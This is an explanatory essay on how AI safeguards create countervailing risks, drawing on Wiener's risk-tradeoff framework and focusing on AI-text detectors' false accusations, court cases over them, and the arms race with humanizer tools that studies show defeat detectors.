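# When AI safeguards cause harms of their own

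## What a countervailing risk is and how fixes form chains

An AI safeguard is a tool or procedure meant to reduce a particular harm from artificial intelligence. Universities run essays through detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote them. AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop their chatbots from helping with weapons or computer break-ins. When an AI system acts on its own on a company's computers, an automated monitor may watch its steps and halt it. These safeguards also have side effects. A detector can flag a student who wrote an essay unaided, and a classifier can block a security engineer's legitimate question.

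The vocabulary for such side effects comes from health and environmental regulation. In *Risk vs. Risk*, a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, Graham and Wiener (1995) distinguished the target risk, which is the harm a safeguard exists to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which is a new or increased harm the safeguard causes. They classified countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. When regulators banned cyclamate sweeteners as a cancer risk, consumers turned to saccharin, which was then suspected of causing cancer too, so the same people faced the same kind of harm. A levee that sends floodwater on to the next town moves the same kind of harm to other people. An essay detector that reduces cheating but falsely accuses an honest writer changes both the harm and the victim.

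A chain of fixes begins when a safeguard added to address a countervailing risk causes a harm of its own. Suppose a university responds to false accusations by asking students to record themselves writing. The recordings may clear the innocent, but they also put students under surveillance, which may call for rules on who can watch them. Layered safeguards, by contrast, work against the same harm at the same time, as when two detectors check one essay.

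### Detector errors and the base rate

Many AI safeguards score each case and flag those above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of honest or harmless cases that the safeguard flags, and the miss rate is the share of dishonest or harmful cases that it fails to flag. To work out how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine, a teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of all essays that came from a machine.

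In an invented example, a college receives 1,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 100, a base rate of 10%. Its detector has a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest essays | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All essays | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detector flags only one honest essay in twenty, yet 45 of its 125 flags, or 36%, are against honest students. If the base rate falls to 2%, the same detector catches 16 of the 20 AI-written essays and flags 49 of the 980 honest ones, so about three flags in four are wrong. The detector works as before, but a larger share of its flags are wrong because fewer essays are AI-written.

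If the college raises the threshold, it will suspect fewer honest students but miss more AI-written essays. Lowering the threshold does the reverse, so with a given detector the college can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

### Weinberg's technological fix

In the 1960s, Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gave the name "technological fix" to the use of technology to deal with a social problem. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) observed that social problems exist because many people, each acting separately, behave badly. Persuasion has to change all their minds, while a technological fix gets around the problem without requiring them to become better. For example, a safer car protects a drunk driver who ignores every safety campaign. An intrauterine device requires a woman to decide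 about contraception only once, rather than every day as with the pill.

Engineers had told similar stories before him. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces one to Howard Scott, who led a movement of technocrats between the wars. In his story, passengers kept falling from the crowded running boards of streetcars, and neither laws nor policing stopped them from riding there, so engineers built streetcars without running boards. An essay detector appeals to universities for much the same reason, because it is supposed to deal with AI-written coursework without changing assignments, teaching or students' motives.

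Weinberg thought most fixes were less clean than the streetcar. Technological solutions, he wrote, "tend to be incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". (A metastable state holds until something pushes it hard enough.) His chief example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with deterring large wars, though he called the resulting peace fragile. He proposed to steady that peace with civil defence, and to ease the longer-run quarrel between rich and poor nations with nuclear plants that would desalinate seawater. The result was a chain of fixes, in which the bomb addressed war and the other two addressed what the bomb had left unstable. He did not discuss one possible side effect of civil defence, that a rival might see a shelter programme as preparation for a first strike.

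In the article, Weinberg attributes to his opponents the objection that such fixes "create new problems as they solve old ones", though writers often quote the line as his own verdict. These opponents were the "social engineers" who wanted to change behaviour through law and education. He conceded that they were right, but defended the fixes because they buy time.

Twelve years later, Weinberg (1978) put it more bluntly. *Beyond the Technological Fix* described a society in which "fixes are applied over fixes" until it becomes a patchwork of band-aids. He blamed the American interstate highways, one of the most far-reaching fixes he knew, for much of the decay of large cities. But he insisted that social remedies have side effects too. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which the United States adopted to save oil, had probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, but it took time from every driver.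 A university that drops its detector and returns to supervised exams would likewise have to account for the exams' side effects.

Newberry's encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix* describes how the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended such shortcuts in 1968 on different grounds. Critics of better street lighting said that it merely drove criminals elsewhere. Etzioni answered that crime under the lamps had gone down, while nobody had data on where the criminals went. He thought that society often can choose only between treating symptoms and treating nothing. The point is fair, but a lack of data on displaced crime is not evidence that none occurred.

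### Wiener's rule for weighing side effects

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, turned Weinberg's observation into a method. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), he applied the medical word "iatrogenic", which describes injury caused by care, to regulation. His evidence from medicine came mainly from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose reviewers examined over 30,000 records from more than 50 hospitals in New York State. They found that care had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. They found no error by a physician in 72.3% of the injuries, so most of the harm came from treatment that met the accepted standard.

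Wiener distinguished side effects from expense. A hospital with limited staff must decide whom to treat first, and money spent on one patient is unavailable for another. Free and unlimited medicine would solve that problem, but patients would still have drug reactions. Similarly, an AI-text detector would still lead to false accusations against honest students even if it were free.

Wiener used a graph that he and Graham had devised, the risk protection frontier, to show the choices open to a regulator. Its axes measure protection against the target risk and protection against the countervailing risk, and the frontier is the curve of the best combinations that present methods allow. Chlorine and ozone, both used to disinfect drinking water, are two points on such a curve. Chlorine kills microbes well but may cause some cancers, while ozone appears to carry less cancer risk but controls microbes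 less well. Changing a detector's threshold also trades protection against one risk for protection against the other. A better method can push the whole curve outward and reduce both risks at once. Wiener calls this kind of redesign a risk-superior option.

Among the options available at a given moment, his rule is to pick the one with the largest value of

ΔTR − ΔCR,

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risk. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a university can choose among three safeguards and that every harm is equally serious. Safeguard A prevents 20 harms a year and causes none. Safeguard B prevents 80 and causes 30, a net gain of 50. Safeguard C prevents 70 and causes 10, a net gain of 60. The old medical maxim "do no harm" selects A, and so gives up 40 of the net harms that C would have prevented. A policy of ignoring side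 effects selects B because it has the largest headline number. Some reformers proposed that regulation should do "more good than harm", but all three safeguards pass that test, so it cannot choose between them. Wiener's rule selects C.

In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that agencies should leave even important side effects out of their analysis, because they cannot analyse everything and each neglected interest will have some other agency as its watchdog. Wiener answered that many interests have no watchdog. He wrote that "ignore side effects" amounts to permission to do unlimited harm to people without a voice in the process.

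Subtracting one risk from the other is harder than the formula makes it look, partly because risks differ in kind as well as size. In one survey, people preferred death by sudden injury to death by cancer by about a factor of two when the odds were equal. A regulator also has to judge a side effect against the risk it is trying to reduce, since a patient with a brain tumour may accept dangerous surgery while a patient with a headache may refuse a pill that causes nausea. Wiener also warned against overestimating the target risk to be safe. An agency that exaggerates that risk and ignores side effects will intervene too much, which can increase total risk.

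Whether a safeguard does more good than harm can also change over time, even if the safeguard itself does not. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948, when, by Wiener's account, the vaccine was causing more illness than the nearly extinct virus. Vaccination had greatly reduced the target risk, smallpox, but the vaccine's side effects remained.

### How surgery formed a chain

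Surgery is Wiener's fullest example of one fix leading to another. In Britain in the mid-1800s, surgeons amputated limbs to treat gangrene and severe fractures, which could be deadly. But the operation left wounds open to infection, and infections caught in hospital killed between 25% and 60% of civilian amputees.

Joseph Lister developed antiseptic methods in the 1860s to prevent surgical infection. In 1870 he reported that deaths from infection after amputation in one hospital had fallen from 45% without antiseptics to 15% with them. The fall is very large, although a before-and-after comparison in a single hospital cannot exclude other causes. But London surgeons resented the suggestion that their incisions did harm, and England took roughly two decades to accept the methods.

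The caustic antiseptic dressings that killed bacteria also injured the patient's tissue and weakened the body's defences, and Lister spent about twenty years trying different compounds and ways of spraying them. In aseptic surgery, staff instead sterilise instruments and materials with heat before the operation, which keeps bacteria out of the wound without burning it. On Wiener's graph, this is a move to a higher frontier because infection and tissue damage both decline.

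Other chains of fixes that began with the same operation turned out differently. Surgery causes pain, so doctors introduced anaesthesia. Early chloroform often killed the patient, while ether caused vomiting and could catch fire. Safer anaesthetics replaced both, but anaesthesia still carries a risk of heart failure, which creates work for cardiologists. Antibiotics treat infected wounds, but their use also breeds resistant bacteria, which can cause infections that are harder to treat than the original ones.

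Wiener accepts that a long chain of treatments can be justified if each one prevents more harm than it adds. Sometimes a smaller first intervention, such as fewer or gentler operations, would do better. He prefers redesign where possible, noting that antiseptic surgery was much better than the old surgery followed by treatment for infected wounds. But even a risk-superior option has side effects, so people later face a different choice between risks.

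### Why institutions overlook side effects

Wiener argued that competent organisations fail to count harms on both sides mainly because of specialisation. In a hospital, one specialist may prescribe a drug without learning of an allergy that a colleague has recorded. Rules that protect the air can lead factories to put their waste into water or landfill, which a different office regulates. Specialists handle the target risk better and more cheaply, but an office responsible for one risk has little reason to measure how its work affects other risks. A university office responsible for catching AI-written essays can count how many it catches, but it may never learn how many of the students it accused were honest.

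The people who bear the side effects are often easy to overlook. The Harvard study found higher rates of injury from medical care among older patients, the uninsured and patients in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods, even after adjusting for other factors. Small groups with a large stake organise more easily than a scattered public, so people harmed by the target risk may have lobbyists when those harmed by the safeguard do not.

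Analysis also takes money and time, and the target risk goes on doing damage during the delay. Wiener accepted this and revised his rule to say that an agency should keep the combined losses from deliberating and from making mistakes as low as it can. But nobody knows how much a side effect matters before examining it, and the same problem recurs with each further effect in the chain. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) recommends estimating what further study would be worth before doing it, and says that some side effects are too small to act on.

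Fragmentation may lead to more fragmentation. When one agency's rule causes trouble outside its field, a legislature may create another body to handle it. More bodies make coordination harder and side effects easier to miss. Wiener offered this as a possibility that still needed evidence, and he noted that budgets and industry lobbying limit such growth.

### Objections to risk-tradeoff analysis

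Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, two legal scholars at New York University, argue in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that the method looks for a rule's unexpected harms but leaves out its unexpected benefits. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from exhaust poisoning. Aspirin was introduced as a painkiller and later found to help prevent heart attacks. If analysts count only the unexpected harms, regulation will look worse than it is. Rascoff and Revesz add that White House reviewers and the courts made this bias worse in practice by giving more consideration to claims of side harms than to claims of side benefits.

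Wiener later replied that he and Graham had called as early as 1995 for both sides to be counted. That answers the criticism of the theory better than the criticism of its use. In any case, the formula needs only one more term, for side benefits. If a company installs a monitor to catch misuse by an AI system and it also finds ordinary software faults, those discoveries count as side benefits.

Researchers also disagree about how common these tradeoffs are. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous cases that the literature presented as tradeoffs and judged that only a small number were. In some, the supposed new risk never appeared. In many others, a safer alternative already existed when regulators decided, or an assessment could have revealed the danger in time. Graham and Wiener disagreed. In the same issue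 of the journal, Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded to them in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener (2008) wrote a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. Nearly a decade later, Lofstedt and Schlag (2017), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, still held that such tradeoffs are common and that regulators frequently ignore them.

Part of this disagreement is about what to call a tradeoff. If a regulator picks a harmful substitute while a safe one is on the market, the choice causes real harm that the regulator could have avoided. Hansen and colleagues would not call this a true tradeoff. Under Wiener's framework, the harm would still count, and the safe substitute would be a risk-superior option. Hansen and colleagues' finding is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that safeguards must cause harm than against the claim that they often do.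 It also gives regulators good reason to look for alternatives before accepting a harmful side effect.

Wiener thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than it had hurt, and he never offered side effects as a case against regulation. He admitted that the net benefit was hard to test without better data or a way to know how things would have gone under other rules. He also warned that some of his own examples were probably exaggerated. The added risk to workers who remove asbestos, for instance, is the difference between the dangers of that work and those they would face in another job, but critics of removal cited the full danger. A count of an essay detector's false accusations needs the same adjustment. Teachers also suspect honest students without any software, so the countervailing risk is only what the detector adds.

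## False accusations: how AI-text detectors flag honest writers

An AI-text detector usually receives only the finished text, with no record of who typed it or how long it took. It has to estimate from the style whether a language model wrote the text, so it can rate an honest writer's work as likely AI-generated if the style resembles a model's.

### How a detector scores a text

Early detectors measured how predictable the wording was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run an essay through a model and record how probable each of its words was. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number. For a text of N words, in which the model gave the i-th word the probability pᵢ,

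perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave each word a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the text's perplexity is 10. Language models usually generate probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity.

*On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes how the commercial detector GPTZero originally worked. It computed perplexity with a version of GPT-2, a small older language model, even when checking for text from ChatGPT. It also computed "burstiness", the standard deviation of perplexity across sentences, because people tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while a model's sentences vary less. Low perplexity and low burstiness both counted as signs of AI.

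Perplexity-based detectors have trouble with well-known human texts. They fail on the Declaration of Independence because it is in language models' training data, which makes its wording easy for the models to predict, as Emi and Spero (2024) note in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes what may be another case. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them.

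The leading detectors are now classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero, who work for the detector company Pangram, began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, when little AI text was in circulation. They used language models to write counterparts that closely matched human documents in content, so that the classifier could not tell the two apart by topic alone. After training a first version, they ran it over the human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged, generated counterparts for them and trained it again, so that each round concentrated on the human texts it had misclassified.

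A trained classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1. GPTZero now estimates separate probabilities that a text is AI-written, human or mixed, picks the most probable category, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. None of these numbers is the probability that a particular student cheated. They depend partly on the training examples, which may include a much higher proportion of AI text than the work a class hands in.

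A classifier may also learn patterns from its examples that have little to do with authorship. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from 30 measurable features of style and examined which features most influenced the decisions. In their best model for one public benchmark, the number of paragraphs had the most influence, followed by how much a file-compression program could shrink the text, which is a measure of repetition. In a test on 10,000 texts, this model wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 written by people (74%). The wrongly flagged texts had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for the human texts that the model classified correctly, and were about half as long on average. Technical writing with a narrow vocabulary also caused false positives.

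The detector's benchmark score would still have placed it seventh in the competition. Pudasaini and colleagues report F1, an accuracy measure that does not count the human texts a detector correctly clears. Their detector was a small research model, and commercial products train on far more data. But a university can learn little from a high benchmark score about the false positive rate on its own students' essays. When Pudasaini and colleagues tested another of their models on a different benchmark from the one it had trained on, its F1 score fell from 97 to 77.

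### Plain prose and non-native writers

The best-known evidence of false accusations dates from when many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Someone writing carefully in a second language tends to use common words in familiar patterns, as language models do.

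The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues changed the vocabulary and tested again. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The first result is more convincing because the detectors flagged the essays less often after an AI had edited them. It also means that a non-native writer could reduce the risk of a false accusation by using the kind of software whose output the detectors are meant to catch. The second result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake.

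Liang and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2. Newer tools have done much better on the same 91 TOEFL essays. Emi and Spero kept the essays out of Pangram's training data and reported that it flagged none of them falsely, while an updated GPTZero still flagged 7.7%. Both figures come from Pangram, which competes with GPTZero.

### Current false positive rates

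University researchers have since found low rates of false flags too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025, each with five essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers could assume that applicants up to that year hadn't used it and count any flag on their essays as false. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but they supplied the essays and did the analysis themselves.

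The table compares these results with vendors' figures and with a smaller check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts from before 2022. Turnitin sells one of the most widely used detectors, and Pudasaini and colleagues cite the company's own published rate.

| Who measured | Texts | Detector and label | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin (vendor) | Whole documents | Turnitin | Below 1% |
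| Emi and Spero (vendor) | 91 TOEFL essays | Pangram | 0% |
| Emi and Spero (vendor) | 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates learning English | Pangram | 0.09% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% |
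| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 abstracts, encyclopedia pages, news articles and Reddit posts | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% |

The rates depend heavily on which label a university acts on. If it treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating, it will suspect many more honest writers than if it acts only on "AI", at least ten times as many in several of these comparisons. A detector that made no errors in 200 texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence.

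Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still maintains that errors are worst for students who learned English later. That was true of the seven detectors from 2023, but the admissions data don't support it for current versions of GPTZero and Pangram. The question remains open for other detectors. It also remains open for weaker writers, because applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year undergraduates.

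Before running the detectors for their main analysis, the researchers removed page headers, copied essay questions and formatting marks from the admissions essays, a step that a busy teacher might skip. This cleaning changed the label of 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of the total, including 865 that changed from AI to non-AI. Material that the student did not write can evidently affect the result, but the 865 are not a count of false accusations because some may have been AI-written.

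All the low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram come from text that predates ChatGPT or that researchers had good reason to think was written by humans. Researchers cannot repeat the test on ordinary coursework from 2026 because they do not know which essays are honest. Many students now use software that corrects or rephrases their sentences, and it is not obvious when such help becomes dishonest. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a University of Notre Dame study, found no false positives on research abstracts from 2013–15, but the detectors it tested also flagged many abstracts that an AI had only lightly edited.

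### What a flag is worth

As in the earlier college example, a flag is less reliable when fewer essays are AI-written, but a lower false positive rate can offset much of this effect. The table shows the expected number of correct and false flags among 1,000 essays for a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
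| 10% AI-written | 90 correct, 9 false | 90 correct, 0.9 false |
| 1% AI-written | 9 correct, 9.9 false | 9 correct, 1 false |

With a false positive rate of 1%, a flag is right 91% of the time when a tenth of the essays are AI-written, but only 48% of the time when a hundredth are. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

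bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

The share of student writing that is AI-generated has probably risen. According to Do, a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that the share of UK undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. The survey counted students, so the share of essays could be smaller. Among the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged 29% of essays as AI-written with high confidence. If its false positive rate was still at most 0.3%, fewer than one in a hundred of those flags were wrong.

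When more students cheat, a flag is more likely to be correct, but an honest student's chance of being falsely flagged is still f, the detector's false positive rate. The total number of false flags depends on f and on how many honest essays the university checks. Vanderbilt University used this calculation in 2023 when deciding whether to keep Turnitin's detector. It had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, and Turnitin's reported rate of about 1% implied about 750 false flags. Vanderbilt then disabled the detector. Commentators sometimes treat the 750 as a count of accused students, but it was an estimate based on the vendor's rate and assumed that nearly all the papers were honest. At a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 75.

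An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay checked. A student might submit 40 essays over a degree. If all are honest, the false positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it is about 4%.

A detector's false flags are unlikely to be independent, because a student whose style triggers the detector once is likely to write in the same style next time. Suppose 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each and the average false positive rate is 1%, which gives 400 false flags. If the errors are independent, about 330 students receive at least one flag, and most of them receive only one. Now consider an extreme hypothetical case in which the detector flags 20% of the essays by 50 of the students and none by anyone else. The average rate is still 1%, but almost all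 of the 50 students are flagged, and they receive an average of eight flags each. A committee would probably treat eight flags against one student as overwhelming evidence, even though all eight came from the same quirk of style.

In the 2023 data, false flags clustered strongly on particular essays. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, when independent mistakes would have led them to agree on at most about three. However, Liang and colleagues compared different detectors on the same essay, not one detector on several essays by the same person.

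Each applicant in the admissions study wrote five essays, so the study can test whether false flags cluster on certain writers. Pangram's broader label, which includes "mixed", falsely flagged 2.8% of essays in 2022. If errors were independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. If the detector flagged either all five of an applicant's essays or none, the figure would have been 2.8%. It was actually 11.9%. For the strict GPTZero label, the rates in all three years are close to what independence predicts, though they rest on few errors. Clustering by writer therefore seems to have been weak in this group. It could still be strong for people whose style is further from the average, and five essays for one application are a limited test of what happens over a whole degree.

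### From a score to a penalty

Orion Newby's case shows how quickly a detector's score can lead to a finding of guilt. Newby, who has been diagnosed with autism, entered Adelphi University in New York in 2024 through a support programme for students with such conditions. That November, after working on it with a tutor from the programme, he submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied it and sent in results from two other detectors, which had found a 0% chance that AI wrote the essay.

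On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for classes. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and that "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible". He encouraged Newby to object again. Newby asked for an appeal, and the same officer refused it two days later. The workshop was a light penalty, but his parents learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Such a rule is much more dangerous for a student whose style attracts repeated false flags.

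Newby sued in July 2025. In January 2026, Judge Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, had not considered the results from the other two detectors, and had let one official both decide the case and rule on the appeal. The ruling is about procedure and does not assess Turnitin's accuracy. It contains no finding that Newby did not use AI, although CBS News reported one. The law firm Steptoe, in *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, contrasts the ruling with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the court sided with the University of Minnesota because its process was fair.

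In February 2026 a student sued the University of Michigan after it put her on disciplinary probation and required a 1,000-word reflective essay for unauthorised use of AI. She has generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that the university violated disability law and her right to a fair process. She says in her complaint that her conditions are linked to a formal tone and meticulous structure, which a reader could mistake for AI, according to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*. In July a federal judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, law professor Eugene Volokh reported for Reason. The order did not decide whether she had used AI or whether the university had treated her unlawfully.

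According to GovTech, the complaint attributes the Michigan accusations largely to "subjective judgments" of the student's style and to comparisons with AI output, so they do not appear to have come from a commercial detector's score. The complaint also quotes a public post in which her instructor feared that grading had made him "paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere". If her account is right, the case shows that teachers who rely on their own suspicion can wrongly accuse students.

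Outside universities, a flag can lose a writer work without any formal accusation. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client rejected a sample she had written herself after several detectors flagged it. The client confirmed that she had screened the sample but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. If she is telling the truth, the detectors have led an honest writer to make her prose worse, a harm that false positive rates don't measure.

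Students also worry about wrongful accusations they may never face, and the 2026 Higher Education Policy Institute survey recorded this anxiety. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) analyzed 3,789 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2024 and found that posts about detectors were 13 percentage points more likely than other posts to express negative emotion. In student communities the gap was 19 points. Only 204 of the posts came from those communities, and people often post about detectors because something has gone wrong, so the result does not measure how an average student feels. It is better evidence that detectors feature in students' distress than of how much distress they cause.

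### Detectors as one piece of evidence

The alternative to a detector is often a teacher's intuition, which is less accurate than the best software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the one GPTZero had flagged as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About a third of the essays they suspected had been classified as human by GPTZero. The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. Suspicion can therefore lower honest applicants' ratings even in an office that uses no detector, and a detector with a very low false positive rate could clear some of them.

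Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that he does not screen manuscripts with detectors. He thinks some could help overwhelmed editors if the editors check the findings, but that a suspect submission should end "in rejection, not an accusation". This limits the damage to the writer's reputation, though an honest writer still loses the sale. A university cannot do this as easily, because a zero on an essay is itself a penalty.

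Pudasaini and colleagues recommend that universities treat a score as a reason to look more closely and never as sufficient proof, and Do recommends the same. The arithmetic supports this advice when AI use is rare. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds of AI use by 90. If 1% of essays are AI-written, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 0.9 to 1, a probability of 48%. Suppose the teacher then asks the student to explain the essay's argument, and 60% of those who used AI fail, compared with 10% of honest students (these figures are invented). A failed explanation raises the probability to about 85%, and a good one lowers it to about 29%. The detector shows the teacher which essays to check, and the conversation does much to distinguish the honest students from the others.

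This calculation treats the score and the conversation as independent among honest students, which may not be true for some of them. The Michigan student says her conditions affect her writing style and make it hard to defend herself aloud under adversarial questioning. If so, she could fail both tests for the same reason, and a committee that multiplied the two results would overstate the case against her.

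## Evasion and the next countermeasure, in classrooms and peer review

The error rates in the previous section come from texts whose authors did nothing to avoid detection. When students can lose a grade or a degree over a flag, some will try to avoid one, and companies will sell them tools for it. The best known are humanizers, programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors no longer flag it. Detector companies have responded with updates that look for humanized text. A similar sequence is under way in peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication.

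### The classroom sequence

Turnitin released its AI detector in early 2023. It added detection of paraphrased AI text in July 2024 and of humanized text in August 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025). When it announced the 2025 update, Turnitin (2025) said that humanizers had spread over the previous two years, roughly the time since it released the detector. Students have little use for a humanizer unless somebody runs a detector, so the detectors very probably created much of the demand.

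The announcement gave no figures for how much humanized text the update catches or how it affects honest writers. According to its current guide, Turnitin tests every new version on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT, and accepts some misses to keep false positives below 1%. Like the tests in the previous section, these reveal little about students who now write with permitted help from AI. The detector works in seven languages but checks for humanized text only in English. Turnitin last updated the English version in October 2026, but the newest language models the guide lists as detectable date from March.

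Each update also changes what a score means. The University of Bristol noted in *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) that teachers had to resubmit work checked before 27 August 2025 if they wanted the new detection. The same essay could therefore pass in June and fail in September.

Some teachers began checking a document's version history instead of the finished text, because a thousand words appearing at once suggest pasting. Companies responded with autotypers, which type AI text into a document at human speed and add fake typos and corrections. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes a crowded market for both kinds of software, which sellers advertise to students on TikTok and YouTube. Some companies serve both teachers and students. Grammarly, for example, offers professors a tool that analyses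 a document's history, and offers students tools that generate text, humanize it and replace phrases that might set off a detector.

Many honest students also spend $10 to $20 a month on premium tools, partly because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work, The Star reports. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company, called the race "ultimately, a dead end" and urged teachers to accept that people will write most future text with AI. Her company would profit from that outcome, but it also has experience on both sides of this market.

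It is unclear how many students use humanizers. Undetectable AI, which makes one, advertises more than 22 million users, but this is a marketing figure and does not separate students from other customers.

### What a humanizer does to two detectors

Jonathan Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested that product in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026. They collected 642 English abstracts of research papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made three versions of each abstract. It polished the original using only the abstract, polished the original using the full article as well, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers scored every text with Pangram and GPTZero, ran it through the humanizer and scored it again.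 They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts that AI polished | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, after humanizing | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

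Before the AI text was humanized, Pangram caught nearly all the abstracts AI had written from scratch and flagged none of the older originals. Afterwards, both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI versions. They also largely stopped agreeing with each other, and the rank correlation between their scores for the recent texts fell from 0.74 to 0.19. A second detector would therefore have been little help in confirming the first.

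The humanized texts were longer, averaging 229 words instead of 180, and used fewer long and academic words. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the texts kept their original meaning. A humanized abstract that garbles the science could get past a detector but still not satisfy a reader.

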